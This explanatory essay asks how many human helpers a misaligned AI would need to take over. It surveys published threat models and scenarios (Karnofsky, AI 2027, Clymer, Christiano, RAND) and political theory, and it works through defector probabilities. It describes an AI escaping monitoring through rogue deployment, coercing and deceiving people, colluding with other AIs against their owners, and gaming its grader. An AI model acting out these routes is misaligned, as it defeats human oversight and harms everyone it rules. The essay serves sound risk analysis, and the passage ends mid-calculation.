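# Could a misaligned AI take over with the help of only a few people?

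## Takeover, helpers and defectors: the terms and the arithmetic

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over decisive resources and institutions against the will of humanity. People who worry about this mostly have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of their writing is about how such goals could arise and how capable the system would have to be. A narrower question is whether the system would need human help. It might, because people build, house, power and repair the machines that AI systems run on, and govern the companies and states that those machines operate in.

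Most people would presumably refuse to help a misaligned AI take over. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so if 99.9 per cent refused, about 8.2 million people would remain. That count includes infants and the very old, and if roughly 65 per cent of people are of working age, it falls to a little over five million. The 99.9 per cent is an illustration, and surveys of how many people would side with an AI give a less arbitrary figure, but even a much higher rate of refusal would leave many people. Whether they would be enough depends on what the AI would need from them and who they were.

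### Takeover and extinction

Writers on AI risk define "takeover" differently. Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, describes a literal defeat in which AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and leaves out subtler harms such as manipulation. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines takeover as an event in which misaligned AIs, not controlled by any human group, seize effectively all power. He excludes power that the AIs acquire through payment or trade in deals they largely honour.

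Both of Greenblatt's exclusions matter for the question of helpers. If people sold control to AI systems and the AIs kept their side of the bargain, that would be a transfer of power, perhaps a very unwise one, but not a takeover. An AI that bribes an official and pays in full can still meet the definition, because the other people with a claim to what the official guards have not sold it. The other exclusion separates AI takeover from a seizure of power by people who use AI as a tool. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, treats these as two dangers and worries about both. They could look alike from the outside for a long time, and a person might join what seemed to be a human conspiracy while serving a misaligned AI.

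Takeover is also different from extinction, because people could go on living under AI rule. Killing everyone is much harder than ruling them. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research institute RAND, describes his team's search for a workable way for an AI to cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

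A takeover that left people alive and working would not need self-sufficient AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses this term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. In her debate with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she says that self-sufficiency looks like a requirement for full extinction. Human help would therefore matter most after AI systems could seize power but before they could do without people, if there is such a period.

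Estimates of how many people would die in a takeover are guesses. Greenblatt, who calls his notes "pretty low-effort", puts the chance of extinction at around 25 per cent if a takeover happens. He expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the other cases, so his overall expected toll is about half of everyone alive. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, thinks this spreads the probability too evenly. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because he thinks people would fight back rather than die passively as a by-product of industrial growth. Redwood Research's notes mention that killing fewer people might help an AI keep its human allies through a transitional period, which would give it a practical reason for restraint while it still needed them.

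### Who counts as a helper

A helper is any person whose action advances the takeover, whatever they know or intend. The definition is wide because a rented building is equally useful to an AI whether or not the person who rented it knows who will occupy it. Helpers differ in what they know and how freely they act.

A defector is a helper who knows that they are aiding an AI against humanity's control. Some defectors might sympathise with the AI or think it deserves to rule, while others might expect a reward. Karnofsky imagines AIs sincerely promising their allies that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat those who helped them better.

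An unwitting helper does not know whom or what the task serves. Examples are a courier who delivers a package for a company that an AI secretly runs and, in a case Karnofsky raises, a factory worker who assembles robots that contain a hidden means for an AI to take control of them. Some cases are less clear. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky's essay, suggests that rivalry between states might lead people to willingly and knowingly give AI systems a secure site and cooperate with them, with no persuasion or manipulation by the AIs. Guards at a hardened government facility would know that they were protecting AI systems, but they would believe the threat was foreign spies, and there might be no outward sign that the systems had begun to use the facility's security to escape oversight. Such guards are unwitting helpers because they do not know that they are acting against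 human control.

Coercion complicates the division between knowing and unknowing helpers. Someone acting under threat may understand what the threat is for, or may mistake it for ordinary blackmail by a human criminal. Either way, they would have refused without the threat. Karnofsky thinks threats might secure the cooperation of political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs. Such people could honestly say in a survey that they would not help an AI take over, and still give in when threatened. Unlike convinced defectors, they would also have a strong motive to stop cooperating if someone offered them protection.

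The 99.9 per cent who refuse in the opening example therefore limit only the number of potential defectors, which is 8.2 million. People can refuse only if they know what they are being asked to do. An AI might be able to deceive or threaten far more than 8.2 million people.

### What helpers could supply

Physical labour is the most obvious contribution from human helpers, because software cannot by itself lift, carry or repair anything. A technician who replaces a failed power supply in a data centre keeps the AI on its servers running. Robots could do a growing share of this work, and one of the main disagreements in the subject is how many people would still be needed.

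An insider is a person with authorised access to a system, site or institution, and can use that access to help an AI. For example, an administrator might leave a group of computers running after the company has ordered their shutdown. This takes very little labour, but it is valuable because few other people could do it. Some insiders are also keyholders, whose consent or action is required before something important can happen.

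Legitimacy, or political cover, means using human faces, offices or legal ownership to hide an AI's power or make it look legitimate. A company director who signs a warehouse lease for an AI provides this cover. In Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes, human allies buy property and rent servers on which a large population of AIs could operate. He argues that the authorities could find it very hard to detect the danger and respond, because the site would officially be human property.

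One person can supply more than one of these. A government minister, for example, has both access and an office that gives their orders authority. An AI also wouldn't need a person for every task that people now do. Karnofsky notes that customers can generally rent server time without appearing in person, so an AI might impersonate a customer or sign a contract digitally. Where that works, the AI doesn't need a human to sign, though someone still has to maintain the servers.

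### Why a headcount of the willing is not enough

Most of the 8.2 million would be useless to an AI that needed a specific kind of help. If willingness were spread evenly, about 343,000 of them would live in the United States, including many schoolchildren and pensioners. For a willing person to make a difference, they must also be in the right place, the AI must find them, and they must stay loyal until the work is done, without anyone noticing in time to intervene.

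These conditions multiply. Suppose that one willing person in 10,000 holds a post that matters, which leaves 820 people. If the AI identifies one in ten of those, half of the people it identifies go through with the work, and half of these avoid detection until it is done, about 20 people remain. Every fraction here is invented, and other equally reasonable guesses would leave a thousand people, or nobody. Even with an accurate estimate of how many people are willing, we can conclude very little without the other fractions.

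The conditions also affect one another. If one person in 1,000 is willing, an AI that revealed its purpose to people at random would get, on average, 999 refusals for each acceptance, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm. An AI that could identify sympathetic people beforehand would do much better. A helper who is caught or has second thoughts may also expose the others. This is one reason an AI might prefer few helpers to many, and unwitting helpers to defectors.

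### The chance of at least one defector

For some purposes an AI might need only one person inside a particular organisation. The question is then how likely it is that a group of a given size contains a defector. Let *p* be the probability that any one member would defect, and *N* the number of members. Each person refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, the probability that all of them refuse is that number multiplied by itself *N* times, (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability of at least one defector is whatever remains:

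1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is one in 10,000, a group of 500 people has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one defector. The chance reaches one half at roughly 6,900 people and about 99 per cent at 50,000. This value of *p* is assumed only for the calculation and is a tenth of the willingness in the opening example. The table gives the result for other values.

| Probability that one person defects | 10 people | 500 people | 5,000 people | 50,000 people |
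|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The right value of *N* depends on whose help the AI could use. Suppose there are 100 sites, each with 500 equally loyal staff. If the AI needs a defector at one particular site, its chance of getting one is 5 per cent. If a defector at any site would do, *N* is all 50,000 staff and the chance is 99 per cent. If it needs a defector at every site, the chance is effectively zero.

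In practice, *p* varies both between groups and within them. An employer who vets staff may lower it, and an organisation that attracts people who admire AI may raise it. Within a group, a few unreliable members can account for most of the risk. If 490 people in a group of 500 each have a one in 100,000 chance of defecting, and the other ten each have a one in 100 chance, the group has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a defector. That is about double the earlier figure, even though 490 of the members are each a tenth as likely to defect as before.

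People do not always decide independently, because colleagues share grievances, beliefs and friends. Suppose that in one office out of every hundred each member has a one in 100 chance of defecting, and that elsewhere nobody would. The average is still one in 10,000, but the chance that a given office of 500 contains a defector falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The affected offices, however, would have five defectors on average rather than one, which matters a good deal where a rule requires two people to act together.

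### Three views of how many would be enough

There are three main positions on how many helpers an AI would need to take over. The first is that it would need few or none, because a sufficiently capable AI could, as *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it, "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it no longer needed it. The second is that it would need the cooperation of millions. This view draws support from a guess by Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra, that an AI-run society would take tens of millions of people to sustain. The third is that helpers' positions matter more than their number, so a handful of people who control servers, weapons or public offices could achieve what millions of sympathisers without such control could not.

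## The case that a few helpers, or none, would be enough

In a 2022 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. Many people who expect an AI to manage with few human helpers instead have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Karnofsky leaves aside why AIs would want to defeat humanity, and asks the reader to suppose that AIs around the world are coordinating against people.

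### Hundreds of millions of copies, and somewhere to run them

The numbers are large because developing a modern AI system takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation human-level AI might need. In his example, such an AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (roughly 300 million years), or some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

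The result is sensitive to its inputs. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes about a tenth of the computation in the central estimate of Cotra's report, and changing only that input to the report's figure would cut the population to about 30 million. A system that took more computation to train would raise the population, and he says that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give a larger figure than his. He also expects the population to grow, because the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it.

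Hundreds of millions of AI copies would pose little threat if people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky acknowledges that if everyone realised what was happening, humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property under their control where they could safely run servers and factories and build military equipment.

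Human allies could help AIs get the site by renting servers and buying property in their own names. The AIs could give them valuable inventions, or instructions for making money, to pay for it. But Karnofsky also describes ways to do this without allies. AIs might find security holes in the servers of the company that runs them and use the machines for their own purposes while appearing to work hard for the company. If they already operated drones and other weapons, they might defend a piece of territory, or bargain with a government for its protection.

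Once the headquarters was established, the AIs there would make money, buy more property and accumulate weapons until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Its neighbours might not grasp the full threat, even if they saw that the AIs wanted autonomy and were behaving badly. When the headquarters was strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join it. People could shut down the ones they caught, but would struggle to get any use out of their own servers and robots.

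Karnofsky comes closest to giving a number of helpers when he considers a more cautious world, in which people run only a few human-level AIs. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes that world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone with enough computing power could create a large population of AIs. One AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit "a few human allies" and start earning money. It would then have those allies rent more servers until they were running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, they might look like a group of people renting servers for automated trading.

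This plausibly explains why so few people would need to know anything. Renting servers and trading are legal, and no single transaction would look alarming. But "few" doesn't include the server company's technicians, who would unwittingly help by continuing to maintain the machines for a paying customer.

The site would also be large. By Karnofsky's figures, a million copies would need 10^20 operations per second. A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs very roughly 10^15, so the copies would need about 100,000 such chips and as much electricity as a big industrial plant. Better chips would make the site smaller by 2036, and Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could spread across many sites or hide on other people's hardware. But spreading out would require more leases and technicians, and give people more chances to ask who the customer was.

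### Using what people have already built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further than Karnofsky because they assume superintelligence. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the number of AIs would grow quickly. A person takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They expect that once AI is capable enough for a million instances to take over, a million would soon be running.

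They reply that an AI would not have to build its own physical industry from nothing. It could run on human-made computers and take over people's industrial machines. Existing robots could build better robot factories, and existing laboratories could make its biological tools, until it was self-sufficient. They point out that humans built an industrial civilisation starting with no technology, while a superintelligence would start with ours. They present this course of events as a guess.

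If the guess is right, labour is much less of an obstacle than it first appears. People already run power stations, ports and chip factories. An AI that bought electricity and components through ordinary companies would benefit from their work without recruiting anybody, and the workers would have no more reason to refuse it than to refuse any other customer.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could get people to do jobs that normal commerce does not supply by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking them. In If Anyone Builds It's *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison has some force, since a prisoner also works through messages and other people. But those bosses had usually built an organisation before their arrest, and their subordinates already knew and feared them. An AI would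 have to build its organisation and make people fear it while communicating only through a screen.

They also write that a superintelligence might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab", the smallest number of helpers suggested in this literature. The AI would have to know enough biology to get a new technology working through a couple of people's hands, in a field where experts rely on long rounds of trial and error. No AI system has done anything comparable. The claim doesn't hold for AI that is merely as good as skilled people, because skilled biologists already have assistants and laboratories and have not become independent of the rest of the economy.

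### Who helps in the published scenarios

A scenario is useful here because its writer has to decide who does each job, but it is not evidence that events would go the way it describes.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems help to build their own successors. By the autumn of 2027, the company's researchers have circumstantial evidence that a system called Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind. The story has two endings, which split at this decision. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

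In the "race" ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and most senior officials in the US government come to depend on it. It persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and commanders put aside their unease about taking people out of the loop. In 2028, workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to special economic zones for very high pay. Agent-5 uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. Two years later, a successor system no longer needs people and kills them.

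The committee members, officials and factory workers in this story think they are winning a race with China, running a government or earning a good wage. The six who vote to continue using Agent-4 are unwitting helpers rather than defectors, but they are culpable because they have heard the warning and don't act on it. They are also keyholders, because the committee would have stopped using Agent-4 if two of them had voted the other way. The story mentions blackmail only as an occasional resort, for "an especially recalcitrant official".

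*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) tells a more violent story about a system called U3. Commercial and geopolitical rivalry leads people to ignore most of the concerns about it. U3 gains covert control of its developer's infrastructure and spreads to rival nations. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered pathogens that cause society to collapse. From hidden industrial bases, and with "recruited human collaborators", it outpaces what remains of human governments. Besides these collaborators, the armies fighting the war also advance the takeover without knowing it, and such a war could involve millions of soldiers.

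Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover would most likely begin with people handing over work to AI for ordinary reasons. He considers a single AI scheming against a world run by humans possible but less likely. In the scenario he describes in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), AI systems come to run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and do most of the monitoring of other AIs. They would also handle much of law enforcement and fight any war. If all of these systems then wanted to disempower humanity, he thinks they would probably succeed. By that point they might need no further help, because people would already have given them these roles.

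States could also help an AI take over. The description of the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) lists means of takeover that Shulman discusses, including threats of biological attack, cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, mechanical armies, and offers of technology and other advantages to "collaborating countries". A deal with a country might need the consent of only a few leaders but could give the AI the work of a whole population.

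| Scenario | Who helps | What they contribute | Do they know? | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, with few AIs in the world | Recruited allies | Servers, property, bank accounts | Some know; others may be deceived or threatened | "A few", plus the technicians who run the servers |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Committee members, officials, officers, factory workers | Permission, political cover, labour | No | Six votes, then a large workforce |
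| Clymer | Inattentive leaders, armies at war, recruited collaborators | Freedom to operate, chaos, later work for U3 | Leaders and armies do not; collaborators may | Possibly millions in the war; no figure for collaborators in the abstract |
| Christiano | Companies and governments that delegate to AI | Control of industry, policing and weapons | No | Much of society beforehand, perhaps nobody at the end |
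| *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* | Collaborating countries | State support | Leaders presumably know that they are dealing with an AI | A few leaders, or whole populations |

The scenarios support the claim that a takeover could need few defectors, or in some cases none, but they give much less support to the claim that it could need few people. *AI 2027* still requires a construction boom before robots can replace the builders, and Christiano's scenario requires years of voluntary delegation.

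The case for no helpers seems strongest inside an AI company. In the interview *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, Greenblatt describes a company that has handed much of its work to an AI but still tries to oversee it. The AI writes so much of the company's software, and so quickly, that it might use a large amount of computing power without being monitored. He calls this a "rogue deployment". No employee would have to agree to it, though staff would still power and repair the machines.

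### Which steps need more than human ability

Skilled people already do much of what these plots require. They rent servers, set up companies, sign contracts, break into computer systems and lobby politicians, and criminals do some of this under false names. An AI with the same skills could do these things too, and faster if it ran many copies. Kokotajlo and colleagues make this point about persuasion in *AI 2027*. They deliberately avoid giving the AI in their scenario, Agent-5, the power to talk anyone into anything, and say the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than "a typical corporate lobbyist".

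That concession applies only to the politics. The factories in *AI 2027* use designs generations ahead of human ones, and Agent-4 has to build a more capable AI that reliably shares its goals, which its makers failed to do. Clymer's story requires new pathogens and a secret industrial base that works after society has collapsed. As of late 2026, no AI system has publicly demonstrated any of these abilities, or built and held a site that people could not shut down. If AI were only as able as skilled people, the early stages of these stories could still happen, but the AI would take much longer to stop needing people and might never do so.

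Karnofsky answers that large numbers of AIs could make up for a lack of brilliance. Three hundred million competent researchers could achieve a great deal, though probably less than the figure suggests, because many projects have to wait for physical experiments, construction and deliveries. The AIs would also have to keep their plan secret. The previous section's formula for the chance that a group contains at least one defector also applies to AIs. If each of 300 million copies had a one in a billion chance of giving the plan away, and these chances were independent, the plan would leak about 26 per cent of the time. But copies of one system are not independent. They might all keep the secret for the same reason, or all have the same flaw that exposes it. This makes it hard to judge AI conspiracies from experience with human ones.

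Opponents also ask why only the attackers would have powerful AI. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) points out that the scenario assumes technologies far beyond today's, which people could also use for defence. It says the success of the biological attack that ends the race scenario is "far from the slam-dunk" described. If many AIs remained loyal, the attackers would face human defenders with comparable tools, and would probably need many more helpers to overcome them.

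In 2022 Karnofsky considered a version of this objection, that a balance of power among companies and governments would protect people. He replied that it would not if the AIs on every side preferred cooperating with one another to serving their owners. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese systems make such a bargain. Christiano agrees that hopeful futures include good AIs keeping bad ones in check, and he thinks the failure of all the important systems at once needs explaining. He thinks it is possible because developers may train many systems in similar ways, by rewarding results that look good to people. All of them could then learn that controlling the measurements earns more reward than doing the work properly.

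Much of the disagreement about how many human helpers an AI would need is therefore about whether AIs would act together. If they did, the AIs that people relied on for defense would not defend them, and a few human allies might be enough. Otherwise, an AI seeking power would be somewhat like the small Spanish forces in the Americas, which depended on large numbers of local allies.

### What has changed since 2022

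When Karnofsky wrote his essay, companies were not yet running large numbers of general-purpose AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate on the If Anyone Builds It website that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were probably running at once in August 2025. That is less than a thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million, but they put little weight on the comparison because an instance is not equivalent to a person. Speed also matters. *AI 2027* has only 300,000 copies of Agent-4, but each thinks about 50 times as fast as a human, so together they roughly equal 15 million people working at normal speed.

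In tests, AI systems can now find flaws in software, exploit them and copy themselves onto the machines they have broken into, although many attempts fail and the testers provide some of the tools. This makes the first step in Karnofsky's cautious-world scenario more credible than it was in 2022. The tests don't show that an AI could keep the copies running once the machines' owners started looking for them.

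When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, many users protested and asked for it back, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a hint of what an AI could achieve if it were trying to win supporters. They also mention a language model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. Neither case is much evidence that people would willingly help with a takeover, since the users wanted a product they liked and the crowd wanted to see a parade. The parade does show that people can help unwittingly, by acting on false information from a machine when doing so is easy and pleasant. AI agents have since begun to hire people for small jobs.

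Karnofsky also predicted that companies would occasionally catch AI systems lying, stealing or exploiting security holes, and that the world would go on using them. *AI 2027* cites an early case, in which OpenAI researchers reported that models in one training run had cheated the system that graded them. The researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. The cheating was minor, and it would have been strange to abandon AI because of it. But Karnofsky's scenario requires only that people react in the same reasonable way to each new incident until the AIs are powerful enough to take over.

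## The case that a takeover needs the cooperation of millions

Most of the plots in the previous section rely on large numbers of people who keep doing their jobs. According to an old argument in political theory, every ruler's power comes from such people, and a ruler loses it when they stop obeying. If this is also true of an AI, it would need the cooperation of millions to take over, however capable it was, and widespread refusal would defeat it.

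### Power that rests on obedience

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* (c. 1552) why whole nations put up with a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He thought people did not have to fight a tyrant, because the tyrant would fall if they stopped supporting him.

He also explained why people go on supporting a tyrant. He thought guards and soldiers matter less than they seem to. Five or six people keep the tyrant in place because they share in the plunder. Six hundred people profit under those six, and under the six hundred, six thousand more profit from running provinces and finances. Beyond them, hundreds of thousands or even millions have something to gain from the tyranny. The tyrant has to win over only the six himself, but they would be no use to him without everyone below them.

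An AI might shorten this chain by doing much of the work of the six thousand, who mostly keep accounts and pass on orders. It would still need the people at the bottom, who grow and build things, and perhaps a few at the top for political cover. La Boétie gives those few a reason to hesitate, since tyrants ruined or killed most of their favourites. But he also observed that ambitious people kept seeking tyrants' favour despite the danger.

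In *On violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence. Power, in her sense, is people's ability to act together. It belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. Violence relies on tools, so a few people with good weapons can use it without much support. Some revolutions succeed even though governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, because weapons are useless to a government whose soldiers will not fire them. During the Hungarian revolution, she notes, the arms changed hands within hours.

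Arendt thought that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Her one exception was "robot soldiers", which might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". An AI with enough armed drones would fit this exception. She also thought unarmed resistance could fail. A gun produces instant obedience, and she expected Gandhi's campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British.

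Her definition also weakens the hope that an AI would be powerless without human supporters. She was writing about people, but hundreds of millions of AI copies acting together would have something very like power in her sense. They would need people only to supply what the copies could not yet make or do, not to believe in them.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, developed the theory into a strategy for resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He listed six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the people who obey, their skills and knowledge, the habits and beliefs that make them obey, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, so people can weaken a ruler through strikes, boycotts and disobedience.

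A misaligned AI would need some kinds of human cooperation more than others. It would have its own skills, and with enough robots it could punish people without human police. It could perhaps manage without anyone accepting its right to rule. But it would be in serious trouble if people stopped producing electricity, chips and spare parts. Refusal gives people leverage only over a ruler who needs what they refuse to supply. A conqueror who wants the land and plans to bring in other workers can ignore a strike by the people who live there. The rule that active protest by 3.5 per cent of a population can bring down a government comes from campaigns against human rulers, who generally need their people's cooperation, so it may not apply to an AI.

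### What an AI would need to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, is the full account of RAND's search for a way that AI could cause extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

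RAND researchers examined three ways an AI might wipe out humanity, the first of which was nuclear war. They concluded that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises three ways an AI might bring about a launch: a government gives AI a part in the decision, an AI deceives the people who decide, or it gains control of the systems without authorisation. In the deception case, a handful of keyholders would help the AI unwittingly.

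The second route was disease. The team thought that a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but that an AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They did not rule out extinction by this route, but could not say whether it was likely. An AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

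Deliberate heating of the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The team found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but that a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could. They were unsure what AI would contribute. An AI that tried this would have to run an enormous chemical industry while hiding its purpose from international monitors and the industry's own workers.

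The study is about extinction, which is a harder goal than takeover. So an AI that wanted only to rule people would not have to meet two of the team's four requirements: having the objective of killing everyone and being able to operate without human maintainers. The other two, control over physical systems and the ability to persuade people while hiding its actions, do not imply a particular number of helpers.

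Critics of the study make the same point using history, since conquerors seldom need to kill most of the people they defeat. In May 1940, after five days of fighting, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam. The Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered almost immediately. To run the country, however, the occupiers relied heavily on Dutch officials, police and railway workers who stayed at their posts. Critics also object that a capable AI could use routes other than the three the study examined. This makes the study less reassuring about extinction, though another route would probably also require people or robots to carry it out.

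### An AI that killed its maintainers

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that both sides can lose a conflict. An AI that did this would very likely destroy itself, because data centres need electricity, and power stations need staff and spare parts, which somebody has to make. The specialised processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

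An AI might work out how to do all this by itself, but it could not be sure of succeeding without practising first. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI running its own power grid or making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Robots with perfect hands would not be enough, since humans already have good hands and still take years to learn these trades.

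The AI could also enslave or persuade the skilled workers until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts accepts that this could work, but only if the AI secured the cooperation of all the relevant people, who live in many countries and have different loyalties. That would be much harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. An AI with no long-term goals might not care about its own survival, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

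One reader objected that the post overlooks obvious partial solutions. For example, an AI that no longer had to serve customers might run on a small fraction of the existing processors and keep the rest as spares. It might also keep alive the workers it needed. These measures would give it more time to become self-sufficient.

The argument from maintenance is therefore good evidence against an early extermination but weak evidence against a takeover. If Lee is roughly right that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of workers, an AI would have a strong reason to keep those people alive and working. But being needed would help them resist only if they knew they were working for an AI.

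### Thousands of organisations that could say no

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that cooperation would matter long before any physical fight over infrastructure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that new AI abilities spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work before they can use them. They expect an AI to gain control over important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. Organisations can also limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. On their account, a takeover would require many separate organisations, each able to stop, to keep granting AI more authority.

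Current technology mostly supports their view. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

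An AI's good record in unimportant work is weaker evidence that it can be trusted if it behaves well in order to get important work. The number of organisations can also be misleading, because if thousands of them rent the same few AI models, they may all make the same mistake at once. And an organisation that could refuse in principle may not be able to afford to. One argument that control could pass to AI without any plot starts from this point.

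### Losing control through ordinary cooperation

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues, as La Boétie did, that rulers and institutions depend on ordinary people. It argues that economies and states serve human interests tolerably well because they need people to function. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that harms the population from which it recruits them risks a coup. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

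AI could remove this dependence. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might lose business to one that did not, and a government might automate its army or administration for fear of falling behind a rival. Nobody involved would be trying to hand over power. Kulveit and colleagues stress that no AI has to scheme either, because people as a whole could lose influence even if each system did exactly what its users asked. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose any say in how the economy and the state develop. In the extreme outcome, they cannot obtain food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

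Attempts to protect people in one area might weaken them in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. The payments would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for their living. The state would no longer need their taxes or labour, so a strike or a tax revolt would achieve nothing.

In this account, millions of people help without any of them defecting, by buying useful software, cutting costs and voting for lower taxes. This isn't a takeover in the usual sense, because people make every decision themselves and no AI seizes anything. But it would make a takeover much easier, because a misaligned AI that waited for the process to finish would face people who had very little left to withhold.

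The argument describes pressures but does not measure their strength. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure them, such as tracking AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Critics could reasonably reply that people with truly obedient AI systems would ask those systems to warn them and help them organise. Whether that would be enough depends on competition, since a company warned that it is giving up too much control may continue anyway if it expects to go bankrupt otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

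### Why a mass refusal is hard to start

To refuse to help a takeover, people also have to recognise that they are being asked to help one. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it. If specialists have not agreed on the signs, a worker at a power station is unlikely to recognise them.

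Even people who knew exactly what was happening would have to act together. Suppose that 1,000 technicians keep an AI's data centres running. If at least 600 of them stop work on the same day, the AI fails. If fewer stop, it replaces them and they lose their livelihoods. Compared with staying at work, a technician gains one point by joining a refusal that succeeds and loses four by joining one that fails. If *p* is her estimate of the chance that it will succeed, joining is worth:

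*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4

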